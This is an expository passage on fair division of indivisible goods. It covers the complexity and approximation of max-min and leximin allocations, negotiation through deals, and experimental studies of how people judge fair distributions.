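Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Settling the Computational Complexity of Max-Min Allocation with Ternary Valuations*, give a fast method for finding the best egalitarian allocation when every good is worth either 2 or some fixed odd number to each agent. Suppose the values are 2 and 5, and everyone should get at least 17. An agent with no high-valued goods needs nine goods, while an agent with one, two or three of them needs seven, six or four goods in all. The target is possible exactly when we can hand out the high-valued goods so that the total number of goods needed is no more than the number available. Vu and colleagues turn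 this into a problem of pairing goods with places, for which fast methods exist, and then search for the highest possible target.

Fast methods also exist when the values are 0 and 1, or 1 and some larger whole number, but small changes to the values can make the problem hard again. If the values are 3 and 4, even getting within a certain constant factor of the best minimum is NP-hard, although Vu and colleagues can always get within a factor of about 1.22.

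### Approximating the best minimum

An approximation method with factor c always finds an allocation whose minimum utility is at least 1/c of the best possible. With additive utilities, guaranteeing any factor below 2 is NP-hard, and the factors that fast methods achieve are much larger. *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a method with a factor of order √n for n agents, so a hundred times as many agents makes the guarantee ten times weaker. An older method achieves a factor of order m to the power ε for m goods, for any fixed ε > 0, but takes longer as ε gets smaller. Nobody knows whether a fast method can guarantee a constant factor.

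The guarantees are better in special cases. If all agents have the same additive utilities, fast methods can get as close to the best minimum as we like. In the "Santa Claus" case, each good has one fixed value, but only some agents want it. For this case, Boehmer and Huang (2026), in *Integrality Gap of 3.4 for Santa Claus*, report a fast method that gets within a factor of 4 of the best minimum.

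They also show how to estimate the best minimum more closely than this. For a target T, each agent may hold fractions of several bundles, provided each bundle is worth at least T to that agent. Each agent's fractions must add up to at least 1, and no good may be used more than once in total. Every real allocation with a minimum of T meets these conditions, so the highest T for which they can be met is at least the best minimum. Boehmer and Huang prove that it is at most 3.4 times the best minimum. We can compute this T as accurately as we like, but their proof gives no fast way to find an allocation that achieves the guarantee.

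### Leximin, one level at a time

To find a leximin allocation, we can maximise the lowest utility, hold it at that level, maximise the second lowest, and so on. For a divisible resource, *Truthful Cake Sharing* (2021) does this by fixing one agent's utility at a time. It finds the highest possible minimum utility, then finds an agent who can't rise above that minimum without pushing someone else below it. It fixes that agent's utility at the minimum and repeats these steps for the others.

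With indivisible goods, there may be no agent who gets exactly the best minimum in every allocation that achieves it. If two agents share three identical goods worth 1 each, the best minimum is 1. Either agent could have 2 while the other has 1, but they can't both have 2. If the goods were divisible, averaging these two allocations would give each agent 1.5, so the best minimum would be higher than 1.

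We can avoid the problem by fixing levels instead of agents. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that maximises the Lorenz partial sums in order: first L₁, then L₂ without lowering L₁, then L₃ without lowering either, and so on. Once the earlier sums are fixed, raising the next one is the same as raising the next-lowest utility. In the nine-allocation example, L₁ is always 0 and only (5, 0, 6) has the largest L₂, so the method selects it in two rounds.

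With indivisible goods, even finding the largest L₁ is NP-hard, so exact methods rely on searches that can be slow in the worst case. Bouveret and Lemaître's *Finding leximin-optimal solutions using constraint programming* compares several of these methods on auctions in which people bid for bundles.

*Optimal Allocations under Strongly Pigou-Dalton Criteria* gives a fast method for cases where every good is worth 0 or 1 to each agent. It assigns a penalty of 0 to each agent's first good, 1 to its second, 2 to its third, and so on, and minimises the total penalty. This favours even divisions, since (2, 2) has a total penalty of 2 and (3, 1) has a total of 3. The method places one good at a time, passing others along a chain of agents where necessary, so that the extra unit of utility goes to the agent with the fewest goods among those the chain can reach. For m goods and n agents, the number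 of steps is at most proportional to m²n, which equals 36,000 for 60 goods and ten agents.

### Leximin over lotteries

Leximin is much easier to compute if we allow lotteries and judge them by the agents' expected utilities. In the three-good example, the highest minimum utility without a lottery is 5. A coin toss between (9, 4) and (4, 9) gives each agent an expected utility of 6.5. No lottery can give a higher minimum, because no allocation has a sum above 13, and the lower of two expected utilities can't exceed half their sum.

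Both outcomes of this coin toss have the largest sum. Hartman and colleagues show more generally that a leximin lottery can be built from solutions to utilitarian problems. Their method needs only a procedure that finds an allocation with the largest weighted sum of utilities for any weights. When utilities are additive, the procedure multiplies each agent's values by that agent's weight and gives each good to the agent with the highest result. Each choice of weights sets an upper limit on the lowest expected utility, just as equal weights gave the limit of 6.5. With the right weights, some lottery reaches the limit. The method then repeats this for the second-lowest expected utility, and so on.

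The reduction also works with an approximate utilitarian procedure. If the procedure always achieves a given fraction of the largest weighted sum, the lottery is a leximin approximation with the same fraction. When an extra good never adds more value to a larger bundle than to a smaller one, the fraction is about 63 per cent with high probability, and doing better is NP-hard.

However, lotteries avoid the hard problem partly because expected utility doesn't measure how unequal the final outcome is. Suppose two agents both value five goods at 10, 7, 7, 3 and 3. Tossing a coin for the whole set gives each an expected utility of 15. So does dividing the goods into bundles worth 14 and 16 and tossing a coin for the larger one. Leximin over expected utilities ranks these lotteries equally, although the first always leaves one agent with nothing. Someone who also cares about equality in the final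 outcome would prefer the second lottery, but finding the most even bundles means solving the original problem.

### Testing for Pareto optimality

With additive utilities, finding a Pareto optimal allocation is easy, because any allocation with the largest sum of utilities is Pareto optimal. Testing whether a particular allocation is Pareto optimal is much harder. De Keijzer, Bouveret and colleagues (2009) proved in *On the Complexity of Efficiency and Envy-Freeness in Fair Division* that this problem is coNP-complete, so detecting a dominated allocation is as hard as Partition. Showing a better allocation is enough to prove that an allocation is dominated, but there may be no short proof that one is Pareto optimal.

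In *Efficient Reallocation under Additive and Responsive Preferences*, Aziz, Biró and colleagues (2016) give a short argument that testing for Pareto optimality is hard even with two agents. Suppose both agents value five goods at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, and a special good is worth 15 to agent 1 and 15.5 to agent 2. Agent 1 starts with the special good and agent 2 with the rest, for utilities of (15, 30). If agent 1 trades the special good for the goods worth 8 and 7, the utilities become (15, 30.5), so the original allocation was dominated.

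If the goods are instead worth 10, 7, 7, 3 and 3, no such trade exists. Agent 1 would want at least 15 for the special good, and the least valuable bundle that meets this is worth 16. Agent 2 would be left with 14 + 15.5 = 29.5, which is less than its original 30. The starting allocation is therefore Pareto optimal exactly when the numbers can't be split into equal halves.

Testing whether an allocation is Pareto optimal is easy in some cases, such as when every agent values each good at one of the same two values, or when each agent values every good more than all the goods they rank below it combined. The test is hard in general, though, so agents who already own goods can't count on a fast way to find a Pareto optimum that leaves none of them worse off. If they had one, they could use it to test their current allocation.

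### Letting the agents trade

We could let the agents improve the current allocation by making deals instead of computing the best one centrally. Endriss and colleagues define a deal as a move from one allocation to another. A deal can involve any number of agents and goods. They study where negotiation ends under different rules for accepting deals.

| Agents accept a deal if | Every deal improves | Negotiation ends at |
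|---|---|---|
| everyone involved gains, after payments | the sum | the largest sum |
| nobody loses and somebody gains, without payments | the sum | a Pareto optimum |
| the lowest utility among those involved rises | the leximin ranking | the best minimum |

The three proofs have the same structure. Each deal improves the measure in the middle column, so the agents never return to an earlier allocation. There are finitely many allocations, so negotiation must stop. If it stopped before reaching the goal, a single deal to a better allocation would still be acceptable, which is a contradiction.

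### Deals with payments

Payments can make a deal benefit every agent exactly when the deal raises the sum of utilities. If every agent gains more than they pay, the sum must rise, because the payments cancel out. Conversely, if the sum rises, the agents can choose payments that divide the increase equally.

In an example from Endriss and colleagues, agent 1 values one resource at 2, another at 3, and the pair at 7. Agent 2 values each resource at 3 and the pair at 8. Agent 1 starts with both resources.

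- Selling only the first resource costs agent 1 four units and gains agent 2 three.
- Selling only the second costs agent 1 five units and gains agent 2 three.
- Selling both costs agent 1 seven units and gains agent 2 eight, so a price of 7.5 leaves each of them half a unit better off.

No price makes either single sale worthwhile for both agents, so they can reach the largest sum only by trading both resources in one deal. The model assumes that agents judge each deal on its own, so agent 1 won't accept a loss on one sale to make the other, as a far-sighted agent might.

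Larger deals can be necessary too. In the nine-allocation example, moving from (5, 0, 6) to (0, 17, 0) requires agent 2 to buy from both other agents at once, because buying either resource alone would lower the sum. Endriss and colleagues prove that any deal that doesn't split into separate deals between different groups is necessary for some choice of utilities and starting allocation. They give the target allocation the largest sum and the starting allocation the second largest, so no other deal can raise the sum.

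When utilities are additive, agents can reach the largest total utility by selling one good at a time. If the total can still increase, some agent values a good more than its holder does, and the two can agree on a price. Each sale moves a good to someone who values it more, so with n agents, no good changes hands more than n − 1 times.

Payments don't guarantee a fair result. In the two-good example, payments could leave each agent with 6.5. But if agent 1 starts with both goods, the sum is already as large as possible, so no trade happens and agent 2 gets nothing. The theorem also assumes that agents have enough money and that bargaining over the price doesn't prevent a worthwhile deal.

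### Deals without payments

Without payments, agents can reach a Pareto optimum, but which one depends on where they start. All four allocations in the two-good example are Pareto optimal, so the agents would keep whichever one they started with. Endriss and colleagues require only that nobody loses from a deal, which means an agent must be willing to give away a good it has no use for. If every good is worth 0 or 1 to each agent, such gifts are enough to reach the largest sum of utilities, because any good that its holder doesn't want can go to someone who does.

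Reaching the best minimum requires some agents to accept losses. Swapping the glass and the wine takes Bob and Mary from (3, 7) to (12, 5), which raises the minimum from 3 to 5. The swap isn't a Pareto improvement, because Mary loses two units, or a Pigou–Dalton transfer, because the gap widens. Endriss and colleagues therefore introduce "equitable" deals, which raise the lowest utility among the agents involved, even if the gap widens.

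Any deal that raises the minimum utility for the whole group is equitable, because it must involve everyone who was worst off. But an equitable deal between two well-off agents can leave the group's minimum unchanged. The proof therefore uses the leximin ranking, which every equitable deal improves, because such a deal lifts everyone involved above the old utility of the worst-off participant and leaves everyone else unchanged.

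Equitable deals don't always lead to a leximin allocation, or even to a Pareto optimum. Suppose agent 1 holds a single good that only agent 2 wants. Handing it over leaves agent 1 at 0, so the lower of the two utilities doesn't rise and the deal isn't equitable. The agents can avoid this waste by accepting any deal that improves the leximin ranking among those involved. Because leximin is separable, such a deal also improves the ranking for the whole group.

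These theorems guarantee that negotiation ends at the best allocation, but not that the agents can find the deals needed to reach it. Two agents with the same values and utilities of (14, 16) can make another equitable deal only if the goods can be split into two bundles of equal value, so looking for one means solving the Partition problem. Similarly, agents who trade without payments may be unable to tell whether they have reached a Pareto optimum.

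When agents value each good at 0 or 1, Endriss and colleagues aim for a Lorenz optimum using only single-good deals that are either Pareto improvements or Pigou–Dalton transfers. This works for two agents. When no Pareto improvement remains, total utility is as high as possible, so a Lorenz improvement would have to shift utility from the richer agent to the poorer one. That is possible only if the richer agent is at least two units ahead and holds a good they both want. Moving that good would narrow the gap, so a Pigou–Dalton transfer would still be available.

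With three or more agents, single-good deals can stop before reaching the best allocation, as they did at (0, 1, 2). The agents then need a chain of moves, which they can find quickly by tracing who wants which of the others' goods.

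## Which allocations do people choose?

The agents in these negotiation models accept any deal that passes a fixed test, but people are less consistent. When researchers gave small allocation problems to students, mostly in Israel and Germany, the answers depended on what the utility numbers stood for and on whether an exactly equal outcome was available.

### The same numbers as needs, tastes and beliefs

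Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked people how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith. In one version, the two want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. A second version describes tastes instead. Jones would pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and nothing for avocados, and Smith would pay up to $0.50 a pound for either. In a third version, the vitamin figures are only what Jones and Smith believe, and nobody knows the true amounts.

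The numbers are the same in all three versions. The table gives each person's total in milligrams for needs, believed milligrams for beliefs, and cents for tastes, counting each fruit as a pound.

| Jones gets | Smith gets | Totals (Jones, Smith) | Needs | Tastes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | (600, 600) | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | (600, 900) | 0% | 4% | 4% |
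| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | (800, 800) | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit | 3 grapefruit, 12 avocados | (900, 750) | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | (1200, 600) | 2% | 35% | 7% |

The maximin division is (800, 800), while (1200, 600) has both the largest sum and the largest Nash product. In the version about needs, 82 per cent of the 163 respondents chose the maximin division and 2 per cent chose the one with the largest sum. In the version about tastes, the division with the largest sum was the most popular choice among 122 respondents. In the version about beliefs, about a third of 145 respondents split each kind of fruit equally, although both Jones and Smith would expect more vitamin from (800, 800).

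Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, who had five minutes to answer a single problem at the end of their entrance examination. The exam setting might have encouraged them to look for a correct answer, but lecture audiences usually gave very similar answers.

Support for maximin also depended on how much Jones had to give up. When Smith's body got only 20 milligrams from each fruit, maximin required giving Jones 4 grapefruit and Smith everything else, for 400 milligrams each. Again, 82 per cent chose it. When Smith got only 9.1 milligrams per fruit, maximin required giving Jones 2 grapefruit and Smith everything else, for about 200 milligrams each. Only 38 per cent of 52 respondents chose this, while 27 per cent preferred to give Jones 6 grapefruit, which provided about 600 milligrams for Jones and 164 for Smith. Compared with that division, maximin gives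 Jones 400 milligrams less and Smith 36 more.

No single power sum fits both of these patterns. A power sum selects (800, 800) from the first list only if its power p is about −7 or lower, because otherwise (900, 750) scores higher. It ranks (600, 164) above (200, 200) only if p is about −3.4 or higher. Different people answered the two problems, so this doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent. But if the groups were alike, many people would give the worse-off nearly absolute priority when helping them takes little from the better-off, and much less priority when it takes a lot.

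Respondents compensated Smith for a poor metabolism but not for a weak liking for fruit. Lowering Smith's figure had the opposite effect when it measured taste. When Smith would pay only $0.20 a pound, support for the maximin division fell from 28 to 6 per cent, and support for the division with the largest sum rose from 35 to 47 per cent.

A criterion that uses only the utility vectors can't treat the three versions differently. A defender of such a criterion can reply that willingness to pay doesn't measure how well off someone is, so the tastes version provides little information about utility. To test the criterion using needs alone, Yaari and Bar-Hillel wrote another problem with the same set of possible totals. Jones now needs a vitamin found only in grapefruit, and can't absorb it without some of a second vitamin, found only in avocados. Smith needs only the second vitamin. Support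 for (800, 800) fell to 37 per cent of 110 respondents, and support for (1200, 600) rose from 2 to 38 per cent.

This may be because (1200, 600) now looks like a fair division of the fruit. Each person gets 6 avocados, which both need, and Jones gets all the grapefruit, which Smith has no use for. However, Jones and Smith also need different vitamins in this version, so giving each of them 800 milligrams no longer clearly makes them equally well off. The result doesn't rule out that respondents cared only about welfare and measured it differently.

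### Throwing goods away

Herreiner and Puppe (2007), in *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, gave 267 economics and law students at the University of Bonn up to ten problems. The students proposed the allocation they thought fairest and could leave goods unallocated. In most problems, they acted as impartial arbiters.

In the first problem, one person values three goods at 49, 46 and 5, and the other values them at 47, 48 and 5. Giving the first good to the first person and the other two to the second yields utilities of (49, 53). This allocation has both the largest sum and the largest minimum, and it is the best one under the utilitarian, leximin and Lorenz criteria. Only 23 per cent of the students chose it. Another 70 per cent threw away the third good, which gives utilities of (49, 48) and so leaves the second person 5 units worse off without benefiting the first.

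Students may have thrown the third good away to narrow the gap between the two people from 4 to 1. They may also have wanted to remove envy, since at (49, 53) the first person values the other's two goods at 51, more than their own 49. A third possibility is that students gave each person their favourite good and then stopped, and many of the written explanations describe doing this. Students didn't have the option of tossing a coin for the third good, which would have given both people a chance at it without wasting it.

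Another problem helps separate these explanations. Three people share four goods, one of which is worth 7 to each of them. Giving everyone their favourite and discarding the spare good yields (32, 33, 32), which 64 per cent of the students chose. Only 16.5 per cent chose the perfectly equal (31, 31, 31). Most of those who discarded a good worth 7 were therefore not trying to minimise the gap. About four in five students chose one of these two allocations, both of which are Pareto dominated.

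The students were more divided when the equal outcome and the best minimum were further apart. In the next example, three people again share four goods.

| Utility vector | What selects it | Pareto optimal? | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| (45, 45, 45) | smallest gap | no | 32.6% |
| (48, 60, 52) | maximin and leximin | yes | 28.1% |
| (48, 40, 52) | everyone's favourite, with one good discarded | no | 18.4% |
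| (48, 20, 97) | largest sum | yes | 7.9% |

Moving from (45, 45, 45) to (48, 60, 52) helps all three people, by 3, 15 and 7 units, yet the equal allocation was slightly more popular. The allocation with the largest sum was unpopular in this problem, but it was popular when the gap between people was small. In a problem where (52, 48, 51) had both the largest sum and the largest minimum, half of 216 students chose it and 9 per cent chose (45, 45, 45).

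Utility vectors don't fully determine these choices either. In one problem, two allocations give the same utilities, (40, 52, 52), but only one is envy-free. The students chose the envy-free allocation more often, by 28 per cent to 12.5 per cent. When envy-freeness conflicts with equality, though, students usually choose equality. In a problem with 5 units of money to hand out, 223 students chose the same allocation of goods. About 66 per cent of them used the money to equalize utilities at (45, 45, 45), and 15 per cent used it to remove one person's envy, which led to (45, 40, 50).

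### When the choosers have a stake

Herreiner and Puppe also asked the students to imagine being one of the people involved. The students could give themselves 60 units and the others 54 and 49, or give everyone 43. About 34 per cent chose the first and 30 per cent the second, close to the split between (48, 60, 52) and (45, 45, 45) among impartial arbiters. However, the choice was hypothetical, so the students lost nothing by turning down the extra 17 units.

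In *Inequality Aversion and Efficiency with Ordinal and Cardinal Social Preferences*, Herreiner and Puppe (2009) report experiments in which pairs of students bargained over four goods for real money. Each pair had ten minutes to agree on a division by computer and got nothing if they failed. In one problem, the options included (45, 45) and (46, 75). Of the 43 pairs who agreed, 22 chose (45, 45), 19 chose (46, 75) and two chose (66, 40). At 24 units to the euro, the equal split gave one player about 4 cents less than (46, 75) and the other €1.25 less.

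Half the pairs did not adopt the Pareto improvement, but some of them may not have noticed it. Only 15 of the 41 pairs who ended at (45, 45) or (46, 75) discussed an improvement on the equal split in their messages, and 11 of those 15 adopted it. Some players may also have turned it down because they expected the other player to object. In *Testing (Beliefs about) Social Preferences*, Chmura, Kube and colleagues studied a game in which two players must coordinate on either an equal outcome or an unequal one that is better for both. The larger the gap between the players' payoffs in the unequal outcome, the less often they coordinated on it. Players' beliefs about each other explained this better than a preference for equality.

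The results were very different in rounds where Herreiner and Puppe hid the numbers and showed the players only how each of them ranked the bundles. In a problem with a similar structure, 2 of 24 pairs chose the allocation that gave both players a bundle of equal rank, and 17 chose one that was better for both. Herreiner and Puppe suggest that a gap in ranks is easier to accept because it might not mean a gap in money.

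They summarise the bargaining with a rule in which the players first look for the most equal allocation, then move to one that is better for both, provided it doesn't create too much inequality. When the players knew the payoffs, 92 per cent of agreements fitted this rule. But in six of those eight rounds the most equal allocation was already Pareto optimal, so the rule predicted only that the players would choose it. In the other two, the rule allowed both (45, 45) and (46, 75), because it doesn't specify how much inequality is too much.

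Envy-freeness had little effect on the bargaining. In *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems* (2007), which draws partly on the same sessions, Herreiner and Puppe compare two sets of similar problems. Bargainers chose the most equal allocation in 66 of 70 agreements when it was also envy-free, and in 62 of 70 when it wasn't.

### The total against the minimum

Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, studied choices without bargaining. Economics students in Berlin each chose one of three ways to pay three people in German marks. Each student chose as person 2, whose payment was usually the same under every option. A later draw determined each student's role and whose choice counted.

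In five of the problems, the option with the largest sum differs from the leximin option. Students who chose neither picked an option in between. Each vector lists the values for person 1, the chooser and person 3, in that order.

| Chooser is | Largest sum | Chosen by | Leximin choice | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the middle | (9.4, 6.4, 2.6) | 40% | (7.4, 6.4, 3.8) | 37% |
| in the middle | (21, 12, 3) | 40% | (13, 12, 5) | 43% |
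| in the middle | (21, 9, 3) | 40% | (13, 9, 5) | 37% |
| richest | (11, 12, 2) | 27% | (5, 12, 4) | 53% |
| poorest | (14, 4, 5) | 60% | (8, 4, 7) | 33% |

Neither criterion alone predicts these choices well. In the last row, the minimum is 4 under both options, so leximin separates them only by its tie-break. Leximin had its lowest support there, which suggests that the students cared more about the worst-off person than about how leximin ranks everyone else. The drop in the total from raising the minimum doesn't explain the difference in support between the first two rows. Raising the minimum by 1.2 marks lowers the total by 0.8 in the first row, and raising it by 2 lowers the total by 6 in the second, yet leximin had slightly more support in the second. The first problem had 68 students and the others had 30 each, so small differences may be due to chance.

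Engelmann and Strobel combined the data to estimate how much each motive mattered. With the other motives held fixed, an extra mark in the total multiplied the odds of choosing an option by about 1.23, and an extra mark for the worst-off person multiplied them by about 1.49. They also tested two measures of inequality that economists had used to explain earlier experiments. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's measure is based on the gaps between the chooser and each of the other people, while Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels's compares the chooser's share of the total with an equal share. Neither measure added much once the total and the worst-off person's payoff were included. When Engelmann and Strobel left out the worst-off person's payoff, Fehr and Schmidt's measure seemed important, probably because it often favours the option that is best for that person.

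They also tested whether students would choose a dominated option. Given a choice between (16, 8, 5), (13, 8, 3) and (10, 8, 1), 70 per cent chose the first, which pays both other people the most, while the chooser gets 8 marks in every option. Many of the remaining 30 per cent may have chosen by mistake, since people often choose differently when they face the same simple choice twice. In another version, the chooser received 7, 8 or 9 marks respectively, and 77 per cent still chose the first option, although it paid them 2 marks less than the last.

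These students accepted Pareto improvements more often than the students in Bonn, but none of their options paid everyone the same. Engelmann and Strobel suggest that inequality might matter more when perfect equality is available. This fits the Bonn results, where many students chose exactly equal outcomes.

Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005) replied in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences* that the choice of participants partly explains the Berlin results. Economics students chose a subject that teaches them in their first semester that efficiency is desirable. When Fehr and colleagues ran the experiments with non-economists, concern for the total was much weaker. This is a serious objection to using the Berlin percentages as estimates for people in general. But the effect of studying economics varies by place. In Bonn, law students chose Pareto optimal allocations more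 often than economics students did. In Israel and the United States, economists divided the fruit for Jones's and Smith's needs almost exactly as other people did.

### Do these judgments count as evidence?

Yaari and Bar-Hillel argue that a theory of justice needs evidence like any other theory, and that people's moral judgments are that evidence. They would reject a rule whose results differ greatly from those judgments. By this standard, it is a serious problem for utilitarianism that only 2 per cent of respondents chose the allocation with the largest sum in the needs version.

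They base this on Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which we revise our principles and compare them with our judgments until further changes would do more harm than good. They accept that a good enough theory could eventually overrule some judgments, but think the study of justice is far from that point.

A utilitarian can object that respondents who assumed extra vitamin has diminishing marginal utility could have chosen (800, 800) on utilitarian grounds. Yaari and Bar-Hillel ask readers to assume that the amounts are too small for this to matter, but they didn't tell the respondents so. This objection is harder to make about the Bonn questionnaire, which gave the value of each good directly, although students may have read those values as money.

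Quick answers may also differ from the considered judgments that a theory should respect. Yaari and Bar-Hillel gave the beliefs version to 44 economists and graduate students, who had several weeks to think about it. More than half still chose (800, 800), explaining that it was the highest outcome at which both people got the same amount of vitamin. But the two amounts are equal only if we measure Jones's fruit by Jones's beliefs and Smith's fruit by Smith's. At most one of those beliefs can be true, so it is unclear in what sense the outcome is equal. Time to reflect doesn't seem to remove the attraction of matching numbers, which may also explain some of the support for (45, 45, 45).

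The discarded goods make it hard to use these surveys against only one criterion. If the 82 per cent who chose maximin for Jones and Smith are evidence against the sum, then the 70 per cent who threw away a good are evidence against the Pareto principle, and so against leximin and Lorenz dominance as well. Someone who dismisses the second group as mistaken needs a reason to trust the first. One possible reason is that the second group may have followed a shortcut, giving each person a favourite good without considering what to do with the rest. Someone who accepts both results must allow that equality can be worth some waste, which none of these criteria permits.

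A theorist can't easily ignore such judgments, because arguments about the criteria rely on them. Harsanyi's example of the mathematician works only if readers agree that a gain of 1 for the worst-off person doesn't justify a loss of 40 for someone else. A survey can test whether other people share that judgment. If most don't, Harsanyi could still be right, but he would need an argument that doesn't depend on their agreement.
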